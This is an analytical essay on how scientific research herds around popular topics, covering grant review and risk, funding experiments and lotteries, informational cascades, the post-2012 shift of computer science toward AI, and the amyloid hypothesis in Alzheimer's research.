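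The value of building on known biology is the hardest explanation to test. Isserlin and colleagues accept that some discoveries require years of experience with one system, and that well-studied proteins can still yield surprises. They argue for intervening on the assumption that the latest paper on p38, a favorite kinase, does less for human health than the first studies of a new one. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Phan and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often papers mention a protein and how much a standard database records about its function. However, databases lag behind papers and omit some kinds of knowledge, so this doesn't settle whether research on well-studied proteins has reached diminishing returns.

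### Attempts to redirect the work

Loosening the usual grant requirements doesn't seem to be enough to spread research across more genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH's exploratory grants, which require no preliminary data, supported work almost as concentrated as the rest of the literature, in which 5 percent of genes account for half of the papers.

NIH has also paid scientists to study neglected proteins. Its Illuminating the Druggable Genome program ran from 2014 to 2023 with a budget of $96.5 million. It covered kinases, ion channels (pores that let charged particles into and out of cells) and G protein-coupled receptors, which pass signals into cells and are common drug targets. The program built a public database and supplied research tools. It also made 98 small awards for work on more than 120 obscure proteins, and these had led to over 60 publications by January 2024 (Sharma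 2024, *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program*). One team found that the kinase RIOK3 is involved in inflammation and defense against viruses, and now has compounds that bind to it.

Sharma also reports growing interest in the three families, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of it the program caused. *FAVA*, a study of links between proteins, used a list of 6,000 proteins that the program still classed as "dark", or barely understood, in January 2022. The Gini coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85, over a period that covers most of the program's life. This is weak evidence that the program failed, because a program limited to three families could hardly have changed the figure for all human proteins.

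Richardson and colleagues built a free program called *find my understudied genes*. A scientist enters a list of genes flagged by an experiment, sees how much research each has received, and filters for those the laboratory can study, such as genes with a counterpart in worms. The team used an early version and noticed *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in aging. Cells need it to copy long genes into RNA, and it becomes less active in old mice. The team therefore predicted that long genes in general lose activity with age, and data from several species supported the prediction. They published in December 2022, and two other groups reported the same pattern by March 2023.

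This is one success, reported by the tool's makers. Richardson and colleagues have also suggested a controlled trial in which papers would name randomly chosen hits in their abstracts, including genes the authors hadn't investigated further. If other scientists studied those genes more often than the unnamed hits, it would show that authors' choices of which genes to mention help keep the rest obscure.

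## How grant review treats risky proposals

Most laboratories depend on grants, and at large public funders a panel of other scientists usually judges the applications. Many scientists believe these panels turn down risky ideas, so those who want to keep their laboratories open learn to propose safe ones.

Scientists feel constrained by how they can spend their funding. Fast Grants, a program that gave researchers quick money for work on COVID-19, later surveyed its recipients. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen, one of the organizers, reported that 64 percent said their project would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the money had sped it up by a few months. He also reported that 78 percent said they would change their research program substantially if they could spend their ordinary funding as they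 liked. Some would have taken on more ambitious work or tested hypotheses that their colleagues thought unlikely. But only 81 people answered, all of them funded by the program that surveyed them, and their answers don't show whether panels reject risky proposals.

### An experiment with reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to new ideas by redesigning a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short, single-author proposals about hormone-related diseases. The organizers recruited 142 faculty members, some who had published on these diseases and some who hadn't, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals. Reviewers worked alone, without seeing the applicants' names, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores.

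A librarian tagged the proposals with the subject terms that PubMed uses. Boudreau and colleagues compared these terms with those on each reviewer's papers to measure how close the reviewer was to the topic. To measure novelty, they calculated the share of term pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, with the closest reviewers scoring proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because the organizers assigned proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, since the closest reviewers were no tougher than others on novel proposals, which might have threatened their work. NIH panels, which know who the applicants are and discuss proposals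 as a group, may behave differently. Danielle Li, an economist, found that they were more likely to fund applicants who cited the panel's members.

Novelty had a larger estimated effect. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

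This second result is less secure than the first, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for each proposal's topic and format and for its author's record. They had the necessary data only for applicants from the university, which left 689 scores of at most 72 proposals. Before the adjustments, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the evidence for a penalty depends on the adjustments. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

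They found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. This is a problem for a popular reform, which is to fund proposals that one or two reviewers love even if the average score is mediocre. If novel proposals get uniformly lukewarm scores, there may be no reviewer on the panel who loves them.

### Which NIH grants win renewal

The medical school's reviewers judged six-page ideas for small prizes and a chance at seed money. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied renewals of the R01, the standard NIH grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete for another round of funding, and losing can close the laboratory. The data covered 103,164 rounds from 1980 to 2015, about 45 percent of which led to renewal.

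They couldn't see the proposals, so they inferred risk from the papers each round produced. They used four measures:

- *Extreme outcomes*: the gap between the round's most-cited and least-cited papers.
- *Disruption*: how far later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on.
- *Pivoting*: the share of topic pairs that the scientist had not published on in the previous five years.
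- *Standing out*: the share of topic pairs that no other grantee in the same area of NIH had proposed to study.

The table compares renewal rates at the two ends of each scale with the rate in the middle, after adjusting for the scientist's age, record and institution, among other things.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Total gap |
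|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points |

These are large gaps when fewer than half of grants win renewal. On every measure, though, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost, and the difference was largest for disruption. The most disruptive grants even did better than those just below them. Panels may therefore be rewarding safe work more than they punish risky work.

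Grants whose papers were more novel, with more new topic pairs, were more likely to be renewed, while riskier grants were less likely to be renewed by about the same amount. This evidence supports the complaint that panels penalize risk, but not the broader complaint that they dislike new ideas.

This study and the medical school experiment measured novelty at different stages, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The medical school's reviewers saw untested ideas, whereas NIH panels saw scientists who had already published something new. Azoulay and Greenblatt also counted a topic pair as new for three years after it first appeared, so a scientist could score well by quickly following someone else onto a new topic. They got similar results when they counted only pairs from the past year, so following others is less likely to be the whole explanation.

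The NIH comparison can't establish that risk caused the lower renewal rates. A grant that produced one famous paper and one that nobody cited might reflect uneven work rather than risky research. Some scientists also never applied for renewal, perhaps because they had moved to a topic that suited a different grant. However, scientists who won a grant after announcing a change of direction in their original proposal had a similar disadvantage. The true penalty could also be larger than the estimate, since the data leave out every proposal that NIH rejected the first time and every grant that produced no papers.

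### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty for risky proposals may be sensible. Scientists tend to be overconfident about their own projects, so a panel that discounts long shots could be correcting for that optimism. But a funder with thousands of grants has little reason to avoid risk for its own sake.

Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think NIH penalizes risky work too heavily. First, on most of their measures the penalty was larger for scientists on their first R01 and for those early in their careers, and on two of the measures it was larger for more novel research. Panels know least about what these projects might be worth, so they have the most to learn from letting them run. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that were cited more in patents. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should be better than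 the safe ones.

The patent result fits that account. But it compares averages, and a panel sets its standard by choosing among borderline cases. Suppose the borderline risky grant and the borderline safe grant are equally good, but a few risky grants lead to blockbuster drugs. The risky group would have a higher average even if the panel treated both groups fairly. The result also reversed for the extreme-outcomes measure after Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for how productive the earlier round had been.

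### How rewarding results discourages risk

The larger penalty for newcomers may also arise because colleagues can't tell bad luck from idleness, the problem Gross and Bergstrom modeled. Their model doesn't cover differences between newcomers and veterans, but it shows how a community of sensible, unbiased people would still discourage risk.

In their main numerical example, each scientist chooses how hard to work, *e*, and how risky a project to attempt, *r*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), so it rises with effort and falls with risk. A published result is worth *r* on average, because safe projects produce minor findings and risky ones produce major findings. The average value of a scientist's work, counting failures as zero, is therefore

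*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

This is highest, at 0.25, when everyone works as hard as possible (*e* = 1) on projects that fail half the time (*r* = ½).

In the model, a single wage represents the pay, jobs and prestige that a scientist receives. Wages add up to the total value of the science. A scientist's satisfaction is the square root of the wage minus 0.1 × *e*², where *e* is effort. Because of the square root, each extra unit of wage adds less satisfaction than the last, which makes scientists risk-averse about their wages.

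If everyone could see effort, the community could give a reward of 0.25 to anyone who worked hard on a project of the right riskiness, whether or not it succeeded. Each scientist's satisfaction would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4, and nobody would have a reason to choose a safer project.

If the community can't see how hard scientists work, a scientist with a guaranteed wage of 0.25 could do nothing and still have a satisfaction of 0.5. If everyone did that, no science would get done, so the community must pay more for results than for failures. The simplest way to do this is to pay a fixed bonus for every publication, but then scientists would choose the safest project they could find, since a trivial paper would earn as much as an important one.

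Paying more for better results helps, but not enough. Even if scientists received exactly what their results were worth, they would choose a risk of one-third instead of one-half, because riskier projects would too often leave them with nothing:

| How the community pays scientists | Risk they choose | Average value produced |
|---|---|---|
| The same wage regardless of results | None, as they do no work | 0 |
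| A fixed bonus for each publication | As little as possible | Close to 0 |
| The exact value of each result | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| Very large rewards for major discoveries | 1/2 | 0.25 |

A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress would choose the last scheme. The scheme that scientists prefer gives more to people with modest results and produces about 0.20. Since scientists largely decide how to reward one another, Gross and Bergstrom expect them to adopt this gentler scheme.

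The problem here is that the community cannot see how hard scientists work. If it could see their effort, even without seeing how much risk they took, it could protect everyone from the consequences of failure, and they would have no reason to avoid risk. Hidden effort also helps explain why funders advertise programs for risky research and then ask applicants what their last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom consider this apparent hypocrisy a reasonable compromise for funders who can check only results.

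The example gives each scientist one project and treats all scientists as identical. Real scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one, or get something publishable out of a failed project, and both would reduce the conflict. Gross and Bergstrom proved that the community's scheme always produces too little risk, but only for cases where effort changes the chance of publication and not the quality of what gets published. In a second example, where effort changed both, they again found too little risk but couldn't prove that this always happens.

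### Funding that tolerates failure

If the demand for short-term results is the problem, funders could wait longer for them. Franzoni and Stephan recount that the cell biologist James Rothman, after winning a Nobel Prize in 2013, said he had had "five years of failure, really" before his first sign of success. If a method has a one-in-three chance of working in any three-year period, extending a grant from three years to six raises a scientist's chance of having something to show at the end from 33 to 56 percent.

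The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US medical charity, gives selected scientists long-term support that isn't tied to a particular project. Its grants now last seven years, and it puts less weight on preliminary data than most funders. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Hughes investigators with a matched sample of NIH-funded scientists. The Hughes investigators used more novel keywords and produced more hits, but also more flops. Azoulay told MIT News that for scientists to branch out, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

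The flops are the most persuasive part of the result. If Hughes had only picked better scientists, we would expect more hits and fewer flops. Its scientists had more of both, which suggests that they took bigger risks, unless they simply published more papers overall.

Matching only removes differences that researchers can measure, such as a scientist's earlier publications. Hughes chooses people for their promise, and its judges may spot ambition or originality that doesn't yet show in a publication list, so the scientists it picks might have taken more risks under any funder. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, note that Azoulay and his co-authors readily acknowledged this. The comparison also can't separate the effect of longer grants from the effect of not having to show early results.

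In a survey experiment described by the Innovation Growth Lab, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of US academics how a hypothetical grant of randomly assigned size and duration would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. The grants were hypothetical, but the result is plausible because two extra years of funding give little security to a scientist who faces a tenure decision in three years.

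### The European Research Council's record

The European Union created the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, and the ERC tells its panels not to avoid risk. ERC grants last five years and average about 2 million euros. From 2007 to 2013, the ERC received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined whether the council was choosing adventurous scientists. They scored applicants' earlier papers with the measure from their own paper, *Bias against novelty in science*. In the published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), they report that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant. The penalty was greater for early-career applicants and for those at less prestigious institutions. It applied even among applicants who had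 already written excellent papers.

One reason may be that panels had too many applications to read carefully. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the study describes panel members taking shortcuts such as googling applicants' citation metrics. Novel papers take years to collect citations, so this would put their authors at a disadvantage, especially young ones. However, the study scored applicants' earlier publications rather than their proposals, and someone with unusual publications may have submitted a conventional proposal, or the reverse.

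Winning a grant made little difference to how novel the scientists' later work was. Established grantees showed no significant change. Early-career grantees did more novel work than unsuccessful applicants, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants' work became less novel. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, a panel can make a whole field more conservative, including the scientists it doesn't fund.

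Other programs for adventurous research have had similar trouble. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) found that scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply to a leading Swiss program, but got lower ratings and were less likely to win. Removing the panel doesn't necessarily help. The US National Science Foundation once let its program officers fund high-risk projects without outside review, but they routinely used only a small percentage of the money available, perhaps because they were as cautious as any panel.

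### Drawing lots

Some funders now use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund and the funder draws the winners at random from those. Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals and reviewers approve 60. A strange but sound proposal that they would have ranked 50th has no chance under an ordinary ranking, but a one-in-three chance in the lottery. The proposal they would have ranked first goes from certain funding to the same one-in-three chance. An idea that reviewers dislike enough to rank 70th has no chance under either system.

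Whether a lottery among acceptable proposals is worthwhile depends on how well reviewers can rank them. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, so a proposal's exact rank depended a lot on who reviewed it. But reviewers close to a topic seemed better than others at telling the strongest proposals apart, and a lottery makes no use of that knowledge.

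The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 to award its small research grants, worth about £10,000 each. The academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs of greater ethnic and institutional diversity among the winners. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants found the result easier to accept.

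In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) studied a trial that used a partial lottery to allocate money for improving research culture. Some participants worried that the lottery was unfair, too blunt or a threat to quality.

None of these results shows whether lotteries lead to riskier research. A more diverse group of winners might ask different questions, but they might also propose equally safe ones, particularly while reviewers still decide who enters the draw. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025). Even then, grants of £10,000 may not reveal much about how a biologist would behave when a whole laboratory depends on the grant.

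## How computer science crowded into AI after 2012

Grant panels can make scientists cautious, but money also helps draw large numbers of them into new areas. AI has attracted researchers from the rest of computer science for decades and now accounts for more than half of the field's papers. One of the most detailed accounts of how such a crowd forms comes from cancer research in the 1980s.

### A theory that came with its own tools

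In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) used interviews, laboratory visits and documents to follow US cancer researchers as they turned to oncogenes. Oncogene theory held that certain normal genes, present in every cell, can change into genes that cause cancer. Fujimura called the shift a bandwagon, meaning that many people, laboratories and organizations committed their resources to one approach.

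Before the mid-1970s, cancer researchers mostly studied hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and the immune system. Molecular biologists played little part because they couldn't yet manipulate the DNA of complex cells. Then they learned to cut, copy and read that DNA, and simplified the methods until outsiders could use them. By 1982 a laboratory could buy a manual of step-by-step recipes and order enzymes by mail. Oncogene researchers gave their probes, pieces of DNA used to find particular genes, to a repository that sent them to anyone who asked.

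Fujimura argues that the theory and the tools succeeded as a package. Researchers used the theory to choose which genes to examine and to interpret the results, and with the tools an ordinary laboratory could do the work within the term of a grant. Together they made problems "doable". One researcher told her that the steps were to identify a protein, clone its gene and then sequence the gene, and that "you can always find money to sequence".

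Each group had its own reason to join oncogene research. Tumor virologists were under attack because their work had revealed little about human cancer, and oncogenes let them study human cells. Molecular biologists gained a way into a rich field. The director of the National Cancer Institute found oncogenes easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. NIH spending on oncogene projects rose from $5.5 million in 1983 to $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that increase may be relabeling, because NIH only created the category in 1983. The institute had also cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years.

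Fujimura found that by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because others had. A graduate student in immunology switched after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." This comes close to herding, but the student also got a grant, marketable skills and better job prospects, which are good reasons to join even for someone with no opinion about the theory. The theory also turned out well, since oncogenes, including EGFR, do drive many cancers.

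### How a few early choices can decide for everyone

People may also follow a crowd because they treat its choices as evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled this behavior in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. In their model, an informational cascade begins when the best decision for people who have seen others' choices is to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

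Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether method A or method B is better, with no initial reason to favor either. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their test results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own test, a rule from the blog post *an information cascade* (2010).

The first researcher follows her own test. The second follows his own too, even when it disagrees with her choice, because the evidence is then balanced. Their choices therefore reveal what both tests found. If both chose A, the third researcher chooses A even if her own test favors B, because two tests outweigh one. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her test, so the fourth researcher faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him.

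If the first two disagree, their tests cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh. The process therefore runs in pairs:

| Tests in a pair | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone chooses the better method |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone chooses the worse method |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The next pair starts afresh |

The crowd ends up wrong with probability

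(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, or 20 percent.

Two matching choices in a row start a cascade only if they put one method ahead by two. After the choices A, B, B, for example, B leads by only one, so the next researcher's choice still depends on their own test.

Pooling the tests would remove almost all of this error. A majority vote of 11 tests would be wrong 12 percent of the time, a vote of 21 about 6 percent, and a vote of 101 less than 0.1 percent. In the cascade, the risk stays at 20 percent however many people join, because on average they rely on fewer than four tests. If researchers with balanced evidence tossed a coin, others would learn less from their choices, and the crowd would be wrong 29 percent of the time.

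A cascade is also easy to upset. Suppose someone published a single test that went against the popular method and was as reliable as researchers' private tests. The next researcher whose own test also went against the method would then have equal evidence on both sides and could break away. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used this fragility to explain why fads can suddenly reverse.

Experiments give the model mixed support. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people to guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Cascades usually formed when the early guesses made them possible. But in Huck and Oechssler's (1999) experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices better than rational updating did. People who follow this rule lose some accuracy but give everyone else more information.

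Scientists also publish their tests, which ought to break up mistaken cascades. But many negative results are never published, so it may be easier to see that colleagues have adopted a method than that it failed for some of them. In the model, a method is also worth the same however many people choose it. In practice, a scientist who joins a crowd gets better tools and more readers, but also more rivals.

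### What seven million papers show

In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, set off a boom in deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Deep learning came with a package much like the one Fujimura described. Researchers could soon download free software and shared datasets, and run experiments on graphics chips made for video games. The Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, followed in 2017.

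Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each year's papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, with no visible change after AlexNet in 2012, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Its level depends on how many keywords they counted per abstract, but it rose whether they used five, ten or fifteen.

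Keywords can become more concentrated because researchers share methods, even if they study different questions. Suppose one researcher uses a Transformer to speed up database searches and another uses one to detect network attacks. Their abstracts will share more words than they would have in 2010.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar trend with another method. They compared the technical terms in full papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, though slightly more slowly after about 2021, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. By this measure, the narrowing was under way before the Transformer was introduced, and well before researchers could have used chatbots to write their papers.

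AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Lu and colleagues define AI broadly, including fuzzy logic, image denoising and QR codes, so the category covers a lot of work that draws little on either breakthrough. Research outside AI didn't necessarily shrink. If computer scientists published a third more papers in 2025 than in 2017, the number of papers outside AI would have stayed about the same.

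To track individuals, Lu and colleagues assigned authors each year to AI, systems (such as networks, security and software) or theory, according to where they published most. They found 918,862 moves between these areas, 53.8 percent of them into AI. Even if all the other moves were out of AI, arrivals exceeded departures by about 70,000. But the total includes all moves since 1990, so it doesn't show how many people switched to AI after 2012. Someone who publishes once a year can also be counted as moving because of a single paper, and students who started in AI aren't counted.

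It is less clear who moved. Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career and moderately established, because the likelihood of moving into AI peaked at age 31.8 and at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output. But their regression counts age from a researcher's first paper, so people at the peak would probably be in their fifties. When they measured standing by citations instead, their estimates imply that the likelihood kept rising up to the most-cited researchers. They also found that researchers were less likely to move the longer they had spent in their area, and more likely to move after a gap in publishing.

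The rush into AI may have strained peer review. In 73,089 reviews from computer science conferences, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suspect that newcomers filled the reviewer pool and that reviewers increasingly faced AI methods they didn't know well. But nearly all the reviews from before 2021 came from one conference, so the decline may partly reflect the later addition of other conferences.

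### The rise and fall of new terms

Lu and colleagues also looked for fashion cycles, in which a topic spreads quickly and then fades. They treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counted as established once at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined after each rise. AI gained more new nouns from these waves than the rest of computer science did.

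The stock of active nouns grew after each breakthrough, but later fell below the growth curve that Lu and colleagues had fitted to it. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, and the stock already seems to be bending downward in the era of large language models. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up ideas faster. A successful approach captures so much attention that researchers have less variety from which to build its successor.

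The theory is interesting, but nouns are a weak test of it. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words before they named parts of neural networks, so their new meanings wouldn't count as new ideas, while a catchy name for a trivial variant would count if ten papers used it. Lu and colleagues found the same cycles with noun phrases, which solves part of the problem. But a term was a fad only if people stopped using it out of boredom, and terms also fall out of use because the method failed or because everyone now takes it for granted.

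The fitted curves are also very flexible, since each has six adjustable numbers and the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, provides only about six yearly totals to fit. The period after 2022 has hardly any data, because confirming a new noun takes a second year and declaring one dead takes three. Lu and colleagues accept that this later period is too short for a firm conclusion.

Language models have also changed how people write. Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common words and found that 796 had surged since 2022 and 199 had declined, with the largest changes in computer science. These words are a tiny part of scientific vocabulary, but they make recent word counts harder to interpret.

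The same cycle appeared in structural biology after two breakthroughs: cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold introduced fairly few new terms but revived many that had almost disappeared, probably because it solved structures that had held researchers up for years. A breakthrough can therefore restore variety in a field as well as reduce it.

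### Why a large crowd is hard to redirect

The size of a field may itself make it harder for new ideas to catch on. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changes a great deal from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. New papers in large fields are also less likely to disrupt earlier work:

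| Papers published in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so authors stay close to those. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none gains a following. The study can't rule out other causes, such as fields settling down as they mature, though field size still had an effect after Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time.

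AI was already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, yet the Transformer took over much of it within a few years. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about their study, offers a likely explanation, which is that tools a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning, still spread quickly. This fits Chu and Evans's finding that a successful paper typically took nine years to join the most-cited 0.1 percent in a small field, but less than a year in the largest fields. Large fields may be open to ideas that can be shown to work immediately but bad at supporting ones that need a decade of work, as neural networks once did.

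Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found across millions of papers and patents that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it affected even scientists who turned to COVID-19, despite the obvious need for research. It may be partly because newcomers get less recognition for equally good work.

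The computer scientists who moved into AI presumably faced some of this penalty, and they would face it again if they left. So even someone who thinks AI is overcrowded may do best to stay.

Conference rules could make this crowding worse. Several large AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom were very prolific and had similar interests. The more reviewing the rule gave to prolific authors, the more the accepted papers clustered around those five scientists' interests. This result is partly built into the simulation, because a mismatch with the reviewer's interests lowers a paper's score much more than poor quality does. The simulation shows only that the rule could narrow a field.

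### Whether too many people joined

The computer scientists who bet on neural networks were right about the direction. Language models now write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and work on AlphaFold won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Most of the field had wrongly dismissed neural networks, and today's crowd exists because a few people kept working on them for decades anyway.

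That doesn't settle how many people should have followed. Suppose each group working on a popular approach has a 10 percent chance of making a discovery worth 100 units, and a neglected approach offers the same chance of a discovery worth 20. The first group to try the popular approach adds 10 units on average, compared with 2 for the neglected one. But once 50 groups are working on the popular approach, the chance that they all fail is about half a percent, so a 51st group adds just 0.05 units on average. That group would add nearly 40 times as much by working on the neglected approach, even though a discovery there is worth only a fifth as much.

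AI research may not run into diminishing returns so quickly, because one discovery can open up others and building the largest models takes many people. If the researchers who crowded into AI had already used up the ideas they needed, breakthroughs should be arriving more slowly. The breakthroughs Lu and colleagues list came five years apart, in 2012, 2017 and 2022, but three events are too few to establish a trend.

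The best evidence on whether too many computer scientists work on AI would come from those who only just joined the field or only just missed out. A funder could follow borderline proposals in AI and in the rest of computer science, then compare how much other researchers used the results. If the borderline AI projects consistently produced less, or mostly duplicated what other groups published within weeks, that would be evidence of overcrowding. It would also be evidence if a small team revived an abandoned approach and matched the leading one with a fraction of its resources.

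## The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's research is probably the best-known case of a field accused of crowding around the wrong idea. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease starts when amyloid-beta, a fragment of a larger protein, builds up in the brain. Critics say that supporters kept rival hypotheses out of journals and grant programs for decades. Supporters reply that the amyloid hypothesis had the best evidence, and that two drugs that remove amyloid now slow the disease.

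### Why amyloid looked promising

In people with Alzheimer's, clumps of the protein amyloid-beta, called plaques, form between brain cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, as *The Lipid Invasion Model* explains it, too much amyloid-beta causes the plaques and then the tangles, inflammation and shrinkage of the brain. If so, removing amyloid-beta early enough should prevent much of the later damage.

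Morris, Clark and Vissel (2014) sharply criticize the hypothesis in *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, but they acknowledge that from the mid-1980s it gave focus to a field with dozens of unrelated theories.

The strongest evidence for the amyloid hypothesis came from genetics. In about 5 percent of cases, inherited mutations make people produce too much amyloid-beta and develop the disease unusually young. Geneticists found the first of these mutations in 1991, in the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from. The gene is on chromosome 21, and people with Down syndrome, who have an extra copy of that chromosome, usually have plaques by middle age. In 2001, Lars Lannfelt and colleagues described a Swedish family with early Alzheimer's whose mutation makes amyloid-beta more likely to cluster.

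Amyloid was also a convenient target for drugs, and researchers eventually learned to measure it in living people with brain scans. In *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, the Alzheimer's researcher Hussein Yassine (2026) calls these good reasons for enthusiasm, but asks whether scientists moved too quickly from the inherited disease to the far more common late-onset form, in which many patients don't seem to make extra amyloid-beta.

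Trials of antibodies, proteins that bind to amyloid-beta and help the body clear it, give some idea of how much work followed. Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, a review for the medical evidence organization Cochrane, found 17 trials that lasted at least a year. The trials tested seven antibodies on 20,342 people, and drug companies paid for all 17. The count leaves out vaccines, drugs that block the production of amyloid-beta, and laboratory research. *Alzheimer Syndrome or Age-Related Dementia* (2025) puts worldwide investment in the billions of dollars.

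### Complaints from scientists with other ideas

*How an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure* (2019), an article by Sharon Begley in the health news outlet STAT, draws on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who favored other explanations of the disease. They said that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had influenced who won grants, who got tenure and which papers the top journals published. Rachael Neve, a neurobiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, called the hypothesis one of the most tragic stories in disease research. Several scientists who had tried to start companies said that investors and large drug firms would back only an amyloid approach.

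Some of them described the leading amyloid researchers as a "cabal". Begley concluded that these researchers were neither organized nor nefarious, and sincerely believed that focusing on amyloid was the surest way to a drug. If she was right, the leaders were following their own evidence, which isn't herding. The charge of herding better fits scientists and companies that took up amyloid because money was available for it.

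Most of this evidence comes from people's recollections. Applicants know that a panel turned them down, but they often can't tell whether the panel disliked their hypothesis or their experiments. Most grant applications fail, including those about amyloid, and Begley's interviews with dissenters can't show whether dissenters failed more often than other applicants.

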